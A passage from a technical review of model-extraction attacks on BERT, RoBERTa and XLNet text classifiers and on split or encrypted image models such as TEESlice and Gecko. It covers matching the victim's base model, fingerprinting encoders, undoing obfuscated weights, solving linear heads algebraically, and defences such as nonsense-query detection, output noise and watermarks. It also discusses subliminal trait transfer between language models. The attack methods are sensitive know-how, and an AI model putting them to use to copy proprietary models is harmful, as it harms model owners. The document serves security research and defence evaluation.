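Not all of this gap is due to pretraining. BERT-large has about 260 times as many weights as QANet, which reaches only 79.6 F1 even with real data. Dividing each copy's score by the same model's score with real data removes some of the difference in ability, but a large gap remains. With WIKI queries, QANet scores 74% of what it does with real data, while BERT-large scores 95%. Training BERT-large from random weights would have been a cleaner test of pretraining's effect.

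Pretraining also helps the owner of a BERT classifier, who needs far fewer labelled examples for the same reason that the attacker needs far fewer queries. BERT-large reaches 84.1 F1 on a tenth of the real SQuAD data, while QANet reaches 79.6 on all of it.

### A stronger base than the victim's

BERT-large got no visible benefit from sharing the BERT victim's starting point. XLNet-large copied the victim better, by 3.1 points with WIKI queries and 1.8 with RANDOM ones, but this lead is about what its general strength would predict, since it is also 2.2 points better on real data. With WIKI queries, XLNet reached 96.1% of its real-data score and BERT reached 95.0% of its own. With RANDOM queries, the shares were 87.2% and 87.3%.

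BERT-large needed almost ten times as many WIKI queries as the stronger XLNet to reach 89.2 F1. It scored 88.4 with five times as many and 89.4 with ten times as many. With RANDOM queries, it needed less than twice as many as XLNet. An attacker can also use models released after the victim was built, so the advantage of a stronger model tends to grow as the victim ages.

### BERT-base against BERT-large

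The most useful evidence on matching comes from four combinations of the two BERT sizes, which Krishna and colleagues ran with WIKI queries.

| Victim | Attacker | MNLI accuracy | SQuAD F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 77.8 | 86.1 |
| BERT-base | BERT-large | 76.3 | 84.2 |
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 75.7 | 83.0 |
| BERT-large | BERT-base | 72.5 | 81.2 |

A BERT-large attacker does better against a BERT-large victim than against a BERT-base one, but the 1.5-point gain on MNLI could come from the stronger victim's better answers in the training data. Answer quality alone can't explain the results for a BERT-base attacker, whose copy scored 3.2 points lower on MNLI and 1.8 lower on SQuAD against the BERT-large victim than against the weaker BERT-base victim.

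Averaged over both attacker sizes, matching the victim's base model adds about 2.4 points on MNLI and 1.9 on SQuAD, while using a larger attacker adds about three points on each. Krishna and colleagues conclude that matching is "a secondary concern". Matching does have the smaller effect in these averages, but not by much.

We can't tell from the grid why matching helps, because BERT-base and BERT-large differ in size as well as in their weights. A small model might have trouble imitating a much larger one, whatever weights each started from. To rule that out, we need victims that are the same size as the attacker but have a different base model.

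### Victims built on RoBERTa and XLNet

Two papers with overlapping authors ran such tests. Both used BERT-base for every copy, varied the victim, and sent real text instead of random words. One, by He and colleagues, used AG News, the four-topic news dataset. *Extracted BERT Model Leaks More Information than You Think!* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2022) used TP-US, American customer reviews from Trustpilot classified by sentiment. The table gives accuracy at a budget of 1x.

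| Victim's base | AG News copy | TP-US victim | TP-US copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (matched) | 90.48 | 85.53 | 85.15 |
| BERT-large | 89.88 | 86.82 | 85.36 |
| RoBERTa-base | 89.45 | 86.66 | 85.40 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.74 | 87.20 | 85.72 |
| XLNet-base | 89.27 | 86.91 | 86.13 |
| XLNet-large | 89.66 | 87.21 | 85.99 |

On AG News, the matched copy was the best of the six. It beat even the copies of RoBERTa-base and XLNet-base, which have the same number of layers as BERT-base, so size can't be the whole explanation. But its lead of 0.6 to 1.2 points is 9 to 18 of the 1,457 test articles, and a different random seed could change the lead.

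On TP-US, the matched copy scored the lowest of the six. Its victim was also the weakest, so the copy learned from the least accurate answers. It scored 0.4 points below its victim, while the other copies scored 0.8 to 1.5 points below theirs. Neither paper reports how often these copies agreed with their victims, which would have been a more direct measure.

Well-chosen queries may also make up for a mismatch in base models. Dai and colleagues tested their query-selection method, MeaeQ, on every pairing of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet as victim and copy, with small query budgets. It worked on all of them, while simpler ways of choosing queries did well only when the base models matched.

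### The RoBERTa victim and its multilingual copies

Keskar and colleagues at first seem to have found a much larger effect. They trained a RoBERTa-large victim on MNLI, where it scored 90.6%. They then copied it by querying it with random words and training on the hard labels it returned. Two of their four attackers used XLM-R, a relative of RoBERTa pretrained on text in more than 100 languages.

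| Attacker's base | Large | Base |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 84.3 (matched) | 74.8 |
| XLM-R | 78.6 | 69.0 |

The matched copy beat the XLM-R-large copy by 5.7 points and the RoBERTa-base copy by 9.5, but these gaps seem to come from model family and size, not the match itself. The gaps were almost the same between copies that didn't match the victim. RoBERTa-base beat XLM-R-base by 5.8 points, and XLM-R-large beat XLM-R-base by 9.6. If matching helped in itself, the matched copy should have scored above the 84.4% predicted by adding up the effects of size and family, but it scored 84.3%.

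This calculation assumes that the two effects add up, and each score seems to come from a single run. If a larger model helps less as accuracy rises, the sum would overestimate the score expected without a matching base model, and so hide a real benefit from matching. Still, these results are much better evidence for using a large English model than for using the same model as the victim.

XLM-R's lower accuracy when trained on real data explains little of its deficit. XLM-R-large, trained on real English data, scores 89.1% on the English part of XNLI, a multilingual test set of MNLI-type pairs. That is not far below the victim's score on MNLI. XLM-R seems to learn less well specifically from nonsensical English text.

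An attacker may still prefer a multilingual base model such as XLM-R-large, because the copy can classify text in languages the victim can't handle. The XLM-R-large copy, trained only on English gibberish labelled by an English-language victim, classified 77.0% of sentence pairs correctly in English, 71.8% in Spanish, 67.6% in Chinese and 60.9% in Swahili. In 14 of the 15 languages, it beat an older type of network trained on the real data.

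Fine-tuning this copy further on 5% of the real MNLI data, about 19,600 labelled pairs, raised its accuracy to 86.2% in English and 68.7% in Swahili. Keskar and colleagues did not report XLM-R-large's accuracy when fine-tuned on those pairs alone, so it isn't clear how much the stolen labels contributed to these scores.

### Copying the victim's weaknesses

Accuracy may not show the benefit of using the same base model as the victim, since equally accurate copies can differ in how closely they imitate the victim. One test of this uses adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make a model give the wrong answer.

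He et al. made adversarial examples from typos. They used the copy's gradients to find the words that most influenced its answer, then misspelled those words, for instance by swapping or dropping letters. They sent the misspelled texts to the victim and measured the share it also got wrong. This share should be higher when the copy and the victim rely more on the same words. On AG News, the victim misclassified 47.5% of the examples from the matched BERT-base copy. For the five mismatched pairs, the share ranged from 27.7% (RoBERTa-large) to 42.7% (BERT-large).

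They also ran the four combinations of BERT sizes:

| Victim | Attacker | Copy's accuracy | Adversarial examples that fool the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 91.0 | 59.3% |
| BERT-base | BERT-large | 90.7 | 37.2% |
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 90.5 | 47.5% |
| BERT-large | BERT-base | 89.9 | 42.7% |

Averaged as before, matching the victim's base model adds less than half a point of accuracy but about 13 points of adversarial transfer. The BERT-large copy of the BERT-base victim is more accurate than the matched BERT-base copy but clearly worse at finding inputs that fool the victim. So an attacker who wants free predictions can use the strongest base available, while one who wants to fool the service has good reason to find out which base the owner used.

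Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*. They point out that transfer scores from different papers are not comparable, because the scores depend heavily on how the attacker makes the examples and how large the changes are. Here the method is the same but the victims differ, and RoBERTa and XLNet classifiers may just be harder to fool with typos, whatever copy the attacker uses. The grid of BERT sizes largely avoids this problem, because it pairs each victim with one matched copy and one mismatched copy.

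He, Chen and colleagues also tried to infer reviewers' gender and age from the copy's embeddings of their TP-US reviews. The guesses were right 64.0% of the time when the copy and the victim had the same base model, and 61.9% to 63.4% of the time when they had different ones. The researchers describe the leak as still severe under a mismatch, but always guessing the most common value is right 61.9% of the time, so the embeddings gave almost no advantage in the worst mismatched case.

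### Hidden traits in newer language models

A related question arises for chat-era models in research on subliminal learning, where a model trained on another model's output picks up a trait that the output never mentions. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, gave small language models a preference for an animal, had them write sequences of numbers, and trained other models on those numbers. Their Pythia models, from a public research collection, include versions of the same size and design that differ only in their initial weights or in the order of the pretraining data. Comparing these versions holds model strength roughly constant, which none of the BERT comparisons do.

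When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, and their median gain was 35 percentage points. When the models had the same initial weights but a different order of pretraining data, those figures were 47% and 6 points. When both the weights and the data order differed, they were 19% and 0.8 points. Traits did sometimes pass between unrelated models, but much more weakly.

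Other recent tests found no transfer between different bases. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not pass between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill by fine-tuning a Qwen teacher to count letters, then having it answer 11,000 general instructions. Training on these answers raised the letter-counting accuracy of a student with the same base by 32.5 points, to 59.8%, in the best set-up. A student based on Nemotron scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

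These students' training data contained no examples of the teacher doing what they were learning to do. An attacker copying a sentiment classifier does get such examples, because every reply is a sentiment label, so a copy built on a different base model can still learn the task. The results fit the pattern on AG News: almost any good model can learn the task from the replies, but much of what isn't directly visible in them carries over only to a model with the same starting point.

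### A frozen encoder makes a match much more valuable

All the victims in the BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet comparisons had fine-tuned encoders, so even an attacker with the same base model started from weights that differed from the victim's final ones. *Pre-trained Encoder Inference* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested image classifiers that each consisted of a small network on top of a frozen ResNet-50 encoder. The attacker sent 50,000 ordinary photographs and trained one of three kinds of copy: a small network on the victim's encoder, a small network on CLIP ViT-L/14 (a larger public encoder), or a ResNet-18 from scratch. The table gives accuracy with soft labels, and agreement in brackets.

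| Victim's task | Correct encoder | Wrong encoder | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 91 (98) | 77 (74) | 19 (19) |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 56 (62) | 9 (8) | 15 (14) |
| Dishes (Food-101) | 63 (76) | 30 (24) | 2 (2) |

Using the correct encoder raises accuracy by 14 to 47 points here, far more than matching the base model did for fine-tuned text classifiers. This makes sense because, with the correct encoder, the attacker only has to learn the small network on top. On objects and dishes, having any pretrained encoder also helps a great deal. On house numbers, oddly, the wrong encoder does no better than guessing among ten digits. Fu and colleagues tried only one wrong encoder in this comparison, and another might have done better.

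### How many queries does a match save?

The studies of mismatched bases all compare accuracy at a fixed query budget and do not measure how many queries each copy needs to reach the same accuracy. The wider literature has the same gap. Oliynyk and colleagues note that a published query budget is only the maximum number of queries the researchers chose to use, and that an attack may need fewer. They also found that papers often omit whether the copy started from a pretrained model.

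Score gains can be roughly converted into query savings where a paper also reports results at other query budgets. For the BERT-base grid, the only available curve is for BERT-large. On that curve, going from 72.5% to 75.7% on MNLI takes about twice as many queries, and going from 81.2 to 83.0 F1 on SQuAD takes about one and a half times as many. Pretraining saved the attacker more than nine tenths of the queries, whereas matching the victim's base model saved between a third and a half if BERT-base improves at a similar rate to BERT-large.

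The other two datasets show that such figures are unreliable. On AG News, the matched copy scored 89.1% at 0.1x and 89.8% at 0.5x, while the mismatched copies scored 89.3% to 89.9% at 1x. Taken literally, these scores mean that the match cut the number of queries by a factor of two to seven, but accuracy rises so slowly with the budget that a half-point change in a score would completely change that estimate. On TP-US, the match saved no queries. The matched copy reached only 85.8% at 5x, and two of the mismatched copies beat that at 1x, though they learned from more accurate victims.

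All these victims started from public, general-purpose models. If the owner pretrained a private base on, say, medical records, the attacker can't match it, and the results for mismatched public models are only a rough guide. Those models were trained on similar text, but a private base may have learned vocabulary that no public model has learned well.

### Finding out which base the victim uses

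Jagielski and colleagues count the public pretrained model behind the victim among the things an attacker may know in advance. An attacker who doesn't know it can try to identify it by fingerprinting, which *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) lists as one of four main types of attack on text models.

Fu and colleagues' method tests which encoder the victim uses. The attacker picks an ordinary target picture. For each candidate encoder, they start from random images and change them until that encoder gives them nearly the same embedding as the target, even though they look nothing like it. They then send all the images to the victim, which should often give the target's label to the images made for its own encoder but not to the others. For one CIFAR-10 victim built on MobileNetV3, the images made for that encoder received the target's label 36% of the time,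 and those made for the other five candidates never did.

The attacker names a candidate only if that candidate, and no other, scores more than 1.7 standard deviations above the average of all the candidates. This rule identified the encoder of 16 of the 18 victims and named none for the other two. When the true encoder was not on the list, the method named a wrong one in one of six cases. The rule can also accept weak evidence. For one Food-101 victim, the correct candidate scored 2% and the rest scored zero. Scores come in steps of 2%, so this identification seems to have depended on a single image.

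Making the images takes about a million queries per candidate, which Fu and colleagues estimate would cost around $100. These queries go to the candidate encoder, so an attacker who has downloaded it pays only for computing time, and the same images work against any number of victims. Encoders are harder to identify in text classifiers, where the attack succeeded in 14 of 24 cases in an earlier version of the paper.

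The method assumes a frozen encoder. Fine-tuning changes the embeddings, so inputs tailored to the public version may no longer fool the victim. For a frozen text encoder with a linear head, the attacker could also put each candidate encoder's embeddings into the algebraic equations and check which set fits them.

Against a fine-tuned victim, the attacker can choose a base more simply by holding out some of the stored replies, training one copy from each candidate base on the rest, and keeping the copy that best predicts the held-out replies. This needs no extra queries. It may not reveal the victim's base, since a stronger model could predict the replies better, but an attacker who only wants accurate answers would prefer the stronger model anyway.

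## Does it become easier to copy a model when only its task-specific part is secret?

Some owners run an unchanged public encoder in the open, often on the customer's own machine, and keep only the task-specific part secret, inside secure hardware or under encryption. This hides the private weights, but the customer still gets answers, and Krishna and colleagues needed only answers to copy BERT classifiers. The attacker also has less to learn, because the encoder is known and has not been fine-tuned. The size of this advantage seems to depend on which of the encoder's features the private part reads. In tests on images, private parts that read only the encoder's final features were much easier to copy than ones that read features from many layers.

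### Why owners split their models

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor that even the device's owner can't look into. It lets a company put a model on a customer's device without revealing the weights, but it is slow. In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) ran three image classifiers entirely inside a TEE on a desktop computer and got between 1.6 and 7.7 images a second. The computer's unprotected graphics processor (GPU) processed 103 to 495 images a second. Some GPUs have secure modes, but in *TEESlice*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) say such a GPU costs about $30,000, compared with less than $2,000 for an ordinary high-end card.

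Encryption protects the customer's data as well as the owner's weights, because the server can compute on an encrypted input without reading it. Computing this way is slower still. *Gecko* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites two systems that need 145 and 188 seconds to classify one picture when they protect the whole of ResNet-50, a standard image network. The paper's own system, also called Gecko, leaves a similar network outside the encryption and takes about one second.

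### Exposed weights that the owner has fine-tuned

Many designs split the model only after training. The owner fine-tunes the whole network, hides some of it in a TEE and leaves the rest on the GPU, where the customer can read it. Zhang and colleagues attacked five designs of this kind. Their attacker downloads the public model, copies the exposed weights into it and trains the result on the victim's answers. The attacker gets only hard labels, and the number of queries is less than 1% of the size of the victim's training set. The table gives the copies' accuracy for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

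| What the TEE hides | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.9 |
| The last layer | 87.6 |
| The first four layers | 93.9 |
| The largest 1% of the weights | 89.9 |
| A random 20% of the layers (the rest rescaled) | 92.6 |
| The non-linear layers (the rest disguised) | 91.6 |
| Small private layers added to a public network (TEESlice) | 31.4 |
| The whole model | 19.9 |

None of the five designs offers much protection against copying. Across 12 combinations of network and dataset, copies of models that used them were on average about four times as accurate as copies of a fully hidden model. The public model is a good substitute for whatever the trusted execution environment hides, and the exposed weights contain most of what the victim learned from its private data.

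Disguising the exposed weights doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can use the public model to help undo the disguise. Some designs shuffle and rescale the columns of each weight matrix, or add noise that the TEE can subtract with little computation. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called Collapse that breaks these designs. The attack works because, after fine-tuning, each column still points in much the same direction as the matching column of the public model.

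The device regularly changes how it disguises a matrix, so the attacker can collect several versions and compare them to remove most of the noise. The attacker then pairs each column with the public column closest to it in direction, and fine-tunes the result on a small amount of labelled data. Zhou and colleagues report accurate copies in tests that included BERT-base and two Qwen2.5 language models. They also propose a stronger disguise, which on average left the attacker no better off than without any weights. However, they tested it only against the existing form of Collapse, which an attacker could adapt.

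### Training only the private part

Zhang and colleagues propose TEESlice, a design that exposes no fine-tuned weights. The owner freezes a public network, adds small private layers and trains only those. The private layers stay in the TEE, while the GPU does the heavy multiplication for the public layers.

The attacker can't compute the private layers' inputs from the public network alone, because those layers feed their results back into it. The TEE also masks everything it sends to the GPU. It adds a random vector r to the features h, has the GPU apply the public layer g to the sum, and subtracts g(r), which can be calculated beforehand. For a linear layer without an offset, g(h + r) − g(r) = g(h), so the TEE recovers the right result without revealing h to the GPU.

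In the table, the TEESlice copy does somewhat better than the copy of the fully hidden model, but far worse than the rest. Zhang and colleagues also gave the attacker up to 30,000 queries on two networks and found no significant difference between TEESlice and hiding the whole model. This makes sense because the attacker starts from a downloaded public model in both cases, so leaving a public encoder visible reveals little that the attacker didn't already have.

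Their test on text, which used the pretrained language model BART and three small tasks, is much less informative. On SST-2, copies of the TEESlice victim and of a fully hidden victim both scored 50.92%, the same as labelling every sentence positive, so the attack evidently failed completely. It had fewer than 674 queries, but MeaeQ did far better on this task with 536, also using hard labels. The BART result therefore points to a weak attack and gives little evidence about how safe the design is.

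Li and colleagues extended TEESlice to larger language models, using LoRA, a common way of adding small trainable layers to a frozen model. They report the same level of protection as hiding the whole model. They again assume that the attacker's queries number less than 1% of the training data.

Encrypted designs face an extra difficulty when private layers feed back into the encoder. Either the customer would have to decrypt each intermediate result to continue, which would reveal what the private layers do, or most of the encoder would have to run under encryption too. *CryptPEFT* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets information flow only from the public encoder to the private layers. On the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, this system classified a picture in 2.26 seconds with 85.5% accuracy, while a model with ordinary LoRA layers took 546 seconds and reached 87.4%.

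Xia and colleagues argue from established cryptographic proofs that the customer learns nothing about the private layers beyond what the answers reveal, but extraction attacks use those answers. The researchers treat that leak as unavoidable and don't test copying, so an owner can't tell from their security argument how many queries a copy would take. They worked only with images and leave language models to future work.

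### How well Gecko resists copying

Gecko also sends information one way, but its private part is simpler. In the main set-up, the customer runs an unmodified public network, ResNet50v2, and collects the outputs of 52 layers. A fixed, public random projection compresses each layer's output to 2,000 numbers, which gives 104,000 features. The customer encrypts these and sends them to the server.

The private predictor scales each layer's features by a learned factor and passes them all through one linear layer. After training, the factors can be merged into that layer, so the private part is a linear head like the one on a frozen BERT classifier, but with 104,000 inputs instead of 768. The customer decrypts the reply to get the full class probabilities.

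Wei and colleagues use so many layers because they worry about what they call a feature-space shortcut. The last layers of an image network have discarded most of the detail in a picture and kept what helps to tell objects apart. If the private predictor receives only those features, the attacker only has to learn a simple final step.

One experiment tested this on Caltech101, a set of photographs in 101 categories. The attacker sent the target model 6,400 photographs from ImageNet and trained copies on the probabilities it returned. The copies started from the same pretrained ResNet50v2 as the target.

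| Target | Target's accuracy | What the attacker trained | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 94.5 | everything | 93.1 |
| Gecko | 95.5 | everything | 85.7 |
| Gecko | 95.5 | everything except the public network | 83.4 |
| Gecko | 95.5 | only the predictor (network and projection frozen) | 55.8 |

The copy of the ordinary classifier came within 1.5 points of its target, while the best Gecko copy was almost ten points behind. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that 85.7% is still a substantial risk.

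The ordinary target appears to be a classifier trained on ResNet50v2's final layer, since its accuracy matches that of a baseline the paper describes that way. If so, both targets use the same public network and differ mainly in how many features they use. The comparison doesn't show whether Gecko is easier or harder to copy than a hidden model with a fine-tuned encoder, such as the BERT victim models of Krishna and colleagues.

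### Why the exact encoder didn't help

The copy in the last row of the table was by far the worst, even though an attacker who freezes Gecko's exact encoder could in principle reproduce the target perfectly. One likely reason is that the attacker made too few queries. For each pair of classes, the predictor has 104,001 unknowns, and 6,400 replies supply only about 6% of the equations needed to determine them. Infinitely many predictors fit those replies, and the one found by training may work badly on new photographs. An attacker who trains the whole network can adjust the features to suit the task. Attackers don't have to freeze the encoder, so the relevant figure for an owner is 85.7%.

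A separate experiment found a large risk in exposing an encoder, which seems at first to contradict this. Wei and colleagues built a second predictor that read only the network's final features, again about 100,000 numbers. On CIFAR-10, with 200 to 5,000 queries, copies of this version were 19 to 27 points more accurate than copies of Gecko.

The two results are compatible because one experiment changed the attack and the other changed the target. Freezing the encoder is a poor way to attack Gecko with few queries. Final features make a target easy to imitate because they are already close to the answer, regardless of their dimension. Features from many layers let the predictor depend on more aspects of the picture, so the attacker has more to learn. In another test, copies of the version with the most features were 26 to 29 points less accurate than copies of the version with the fewest.

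Wei and colleagues also varied how much the attacker knew about the encoder. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who used the same design with a different pretrained network did about as well as one who had the exact network and projection. By contrast, exposing part of the private model's weights raised a copy's accuracy by 43 to 44 points at 5,000 queries.

Fu and colleagues found that the correct frozen encoder helped the attacker a lot, but their attacker had 50,000 queries. They also didn't test an attacker who starts from the correct encoder and then trains all of it, which is the attack that worked best on Gecko.

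### What it would cost to solve for the predictor

All these attacks train a copy, but the algebraic attack on frozen BERT classifiers should also work on Gecko, because Gecko's main predictor is linear, its features are public and it returns full probabilities. The attack needs one more independent query than there are features, or 104,001 queries for Gecko and 769 for a BERT-base head. This is an inference from Gecko's design, and Wei and colleagues do not report trying the attack.

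An exact copy therefore costs more when the model has more features, but a determined attacker could still make one. At Google's rate of $1 per thousand queries, the price would rise from 77 cents to $104. Gecko takes 2.2 seconds for each Caltech101 picture, so one customer sending them one at a time would need about 64 hours. The equations would take up about 87 gigabytes at 64-bit precision, which a large server can hold.

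As with BERT, redundant features would lower the number of queries needed, and small errors in the replies would raise it. Errors could matter more here, because Gecko's encryption scheme gives only approximate results and features from different layers differ greatly in size.

A dishonest customer could make the equations easier to solve by skipping the encoder and sending made-up features, for example with a single non-zero number. Each reply would then isolate the weights for one feature. Wei and colleagues assume that customers follow the protocol, but the server receives only encrypted numbers and has no obvious way to check.

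In Wei and colleagues' tests, increasing the number of features from 2,000 to 104,000 also raised the time per query from 0.3 to 1.0 seconds and the data sent from 1.3 to 10.8 megabytes. Accuracy hardly improved beyond about 20,000 features, so past that point the owner mainly gains resistance to copying.

Returning only the winning label would block the simple algebraic attack. Zhang and colleagues checked 24 Android apps that run models on the device, and all returned only labels. This is harder to do under encryption, because finding the highest score requires comparisons, which Xia and colleagues list among the resource-intensive operations in secure computation. But returning only labels barely hindered the training-based attack on BERT classifiers.

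### From images to text

Gecko's tests cover only convolutional networks, mostly on images, and Wei and colleagues leave transformers such as BERT to future work. The count of 104,000 features doesn't carry over to BERT. If an owner took the vector at BERT-base's opening marker from each of its 12 layers, the head would have 12 × 768 = 9,216 inputs, and 9,217 independent queries would be enough to solve for it, costing about $9 at Google's rate. Using the vectors of individual words as well would raise the number of queries needed, but would also make the private part larger and slower.

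It is also unclear whether extra features would make a text classifier harder to imitate. An attacker who only wants an accurate copy has to learn the cues that the classifier relies on, and on SST-2 these are often single words. If a classifier with 9,216 features still relies on such words, a copy could learn them from few queries, even if many weights remain undetermined. The result might differ on MNLI, where the classifier has to relate two texts.

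Letting information flow in only one direction could reduce accuracy on some text tasks, as it did on image tasks. When Xia and colleagues imposed this restriction on standard private layers, accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.9 points on four image datasets but by almost 29 points on house numbers, which look least like the pictures used in pretraining. They recovered most of that loss by redesigning the private layers, but neither they nor Wei and colleagues tried an equivalent redesign for text.

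Gecko's attackers sent real photographs, but random words can work well against text classifiers. If the customer runs the encoder and encrypts its output, the owner can't see whether the original text was a film review or random words.

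## Can the API's owner detect or prevent the copying?

An owner can usually recognise random-word queries and can sometimes prove afterwards that a public model is a copy. Preventing the copying is much harder. Attackers and customers both want correct answers, so most changes that make the answers less useful to attackers also make them less useful to customers.

### Spotting meaningless queries

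Honest customers have little reason to send strings of random words, so an owner could screen queries with the classifier that Krishna and colleagues trained to tell real inputs from WIKI queries. If the classifier flagged a query as fake, the API would return a random answer, which would be useless for training a copy. The table shows the classifier's accuracy when it was given both the victim's scores for the possible answers and the victim's last-layer vectors.

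| Task | WIKI queries | RANDOM queries | Real examples with shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 99.3% | 99.1% | 87.4% |
| SQuAD | 98.8% | 99.9% | 99.7% |

The classifier had not trained on shuffled examples either. It did worst on shuffled MNLI pairs, which contain the same words as real ones.

A classifier that is 99% accurate can still flag mostly real queries when attacks are rare. Suppose it gets 0.7% of real queries and 0.7% of fake ones wrong, and one query in 1,000 comes from an attacker. Out of 100,000 queries, it would flag about 99 of the 100 fake ones and about 700 real ones. About seven in eight flagged queries would come from honest customers, who would get random answers.

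Krishna and colleagues recommend the method only for tasks where attackers can't easily collect real queries, because an owner doesn't want to reject legitimate text on an unusual subject. The classifier that detects nonsense queries was also trained on only one kind of nonsense, and an attacker might find another kind that it misses. It doesn't catch attackers who send real reviews or news articles.

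### Letting the victim decline to answer

The owner can also train the victim model to reject nonsense queries. In SQuAD 2.0, about a third of the questions have no answer in the passage, and the correct response to them is "unanswerable". A BERT-large victim trained on this dataset gave that response to 97.2% of RANDOM queries and 78.6% of WIKI queries. The table gives F1 on real questions.

| Model | Unanswerable questions | Answerable questions | Overall |
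|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 78.8 | 82.1 | 80.4 |
| WIKI copy | 61.1 | 67.6 | 64.3 |
| RANDOM copy | 70.9 | 26.6 | 48.8 |

The RANDOM copy mostly learned to answer "unanswerable". Always giving that answer would score about 50 on this test set, and the copy does no better overall.

However, the attacker can see which queries went unanswered and change the training data accordingly, so the defence mainly makes the attack more expensive. To get as many answers as before, an attacker would need about 36 times as many RANDOM queries or five times as many WIKI queries. At Google's rates, that would raise the cost from $115 to about $4,100 for RANDOM or $540 for WIKI.

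Honest customers may also get worse answers. This victim scored 82.1 F1 on answerable questions, while the SQuAD 1.1 victim, which always gives an answer, scored 90.6 on a similar set.

### Less detailed or noisier answers

Returning only hard labels instead of probabilities reduces the accuracy of the attacker's copy only slightly. He et al. tested two other ways of changing the output, using real text as queries at a budget of 1x. The first divides the victim's scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, a low one makes them more extreme, and the limit of zero gives a hard label. The ranking of the classes never changes, so customers still get the same label. The second adds random noise to the probabilities, which can change the label.

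The table gives the copy's accuracy, with the victim's in brackets.

| Defence | TP-US reviews | Yelp reviews | AG News | Blog topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3 (85.5) | 94.1 (95.6) | 90.5 (94.5) | 88.2 (97.1) |
| Temperature 0 (hard labels) | 84.6 (85.5) | 93.7 (95.6) | 90.0 (94.5) | 85.6 (97.1) |
| Temperature 5 | 85.3 (85.5) | 94.5 (95.6) | 90.9 (94.5) | 86.7 (97.1) |
| Noise level 0.2 | 85.1 (85.4) | 93.7 (95.5) | 90.2 (94.3) | 85.3 (95.4) |
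| Noise level 0.5 | 82.7 (63.2) | 92.5 (87.8) | 89.0 (76.4) | 81.8 (62.2) |

Changing the temperature never lowered the copy's accuracy by more than 2.6 points, and a high temperature slightly raised it on two datasets. Moderate noise also had little effect. Strong noise made the service much less accurate without stopping the attack. On AG News, the victim's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 76.4%, while the copy still reached 89.0%.

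These defences work better against an attacker who wants to fool the victim. Hard labels cut the share of misspelled AG News texts that fooled the victim from 47.5% to 33.0%, without affecting customers who only need the label. Strong noise cut that share to 20.0%, but a temperature of 5 raised it to 53.3%.

### Why a copy can beat its noisy teacher

With strong noise added to the probabilities, the copy was more accurate than the victim on all four datasets. He et al. conjecture only that the noisy probabilities still contain useful information. A likely explanation is that random errors largely cancel out over many training examples.

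Suppose an attacker sends 100 similar articles about sport, and the noise leaves 76 of them labelled "sport" and spreads the other 24 evenly over three wrong topics. A customer who sends one such article has a 24% chance of getting a wrong answer. A copy trained on all 100 learns to give "sport" a probability of about 76% and each wrong topic about 8%, so its top answer for such articles is always "sport".

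The same holds for soft labels. If the noise εₖ added to the probability of answer k averages zero, the expected loss on a query is

E[−Σₖ (gₖ + εₖ) ln g′ₖ] = −Σₖ gₖ ln g′ₖ

which is the loss without noise. The attacker may need more queries for the errors to cancel, but the best copy is the same. Errors that always point the same way would not cancel. If they were large enough to change the copy's labels, though, they would usually change the customers' labels too.

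### Proving theft with a watermark

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a copy picks up in training and the owner can later look for. Krishna and colleagues had the API give deliberately wrong answers to a random 0.1% of queries and record those queries and answers. A large network trained on the API's answers can memorise the wrong ones. If a suspicious model appears in public, the owner sends it the recorded queries and counts how many of the wrong answers it repeats.

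For MNLI, 0.1% of a 1x budget is about 393 queries. The table shows how copies trained on WIKI queries behaved.

| Copy | Passes over the training data | Accuracy on real pairs | Repeats the planted wrong answer | Gives the victim's original answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 3 | 77.8% | 2.8% | 94.4% |
| Watermark | 3 | 77.3% | 52.8% | 35.4% |
| Watermark | 10 | 76.8% | 87.2% | 7.9% |

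After the usual three training passes, the watermarked copy repeated about 207 of the planted answers, compared with about 11 for a copy trained without them, a difference too large to be chance. The results were similar when the API returned hard labels. On SQuAD, the watermarked copy exactly repeated only 5.7% of the planted answers after three passes, but 74.7% after ten.

Watermarking gives honest customers one wrong answer in 1,000, and it doesn't stop anyone from copying the model. By the time the owner can test for the watermark, the attacker already has a copy that is almost as accurate as one without a watermark. The test also requires access to the copy, so it can't detect one that the attacker keeps private. Krishna and colleagues add that an attacker who expects a watermark can take steps to weaken it.

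Zhao, Li and Wang (2022), in *Distillation-Resistant Watermarking for Model Protection in NLP*, hid a signal in the probabilities instead. A secret key assigns each text a number u between 0 and 1. For half of all texts, the API changes the probability p of one chosen answer to

(p + 0.2 × (1 + cos(16u))) / 1.4

As u increases, the change rises and falls in a wave, and a copy learns the wave along with the task. To test a suspected copy, the owner sends it texts, sorts its replies by u and checks for a wave of the same frequency. On SST-2, the signal strength was above 16 for all copies of a watermarked BERT victim and below 5 for every other model tested.

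With soft labels, the watermark lowered the victim's accuracy on SST-2 only from 92.8% to 92.5%. But Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can remove the signal from soft labels, so they recommend hard ones. The API then has to pick each label at random according to the changed probabilities, which can reduce the chance of returning a correct answer from 90% to 64%. The victim's accuracy fell to 88.4%, while a copy trained on its noisy answers again did better, at 91.3%. The watermark also works poorly when the attacker makes few queries or mixes the answers with a lot of other training data.

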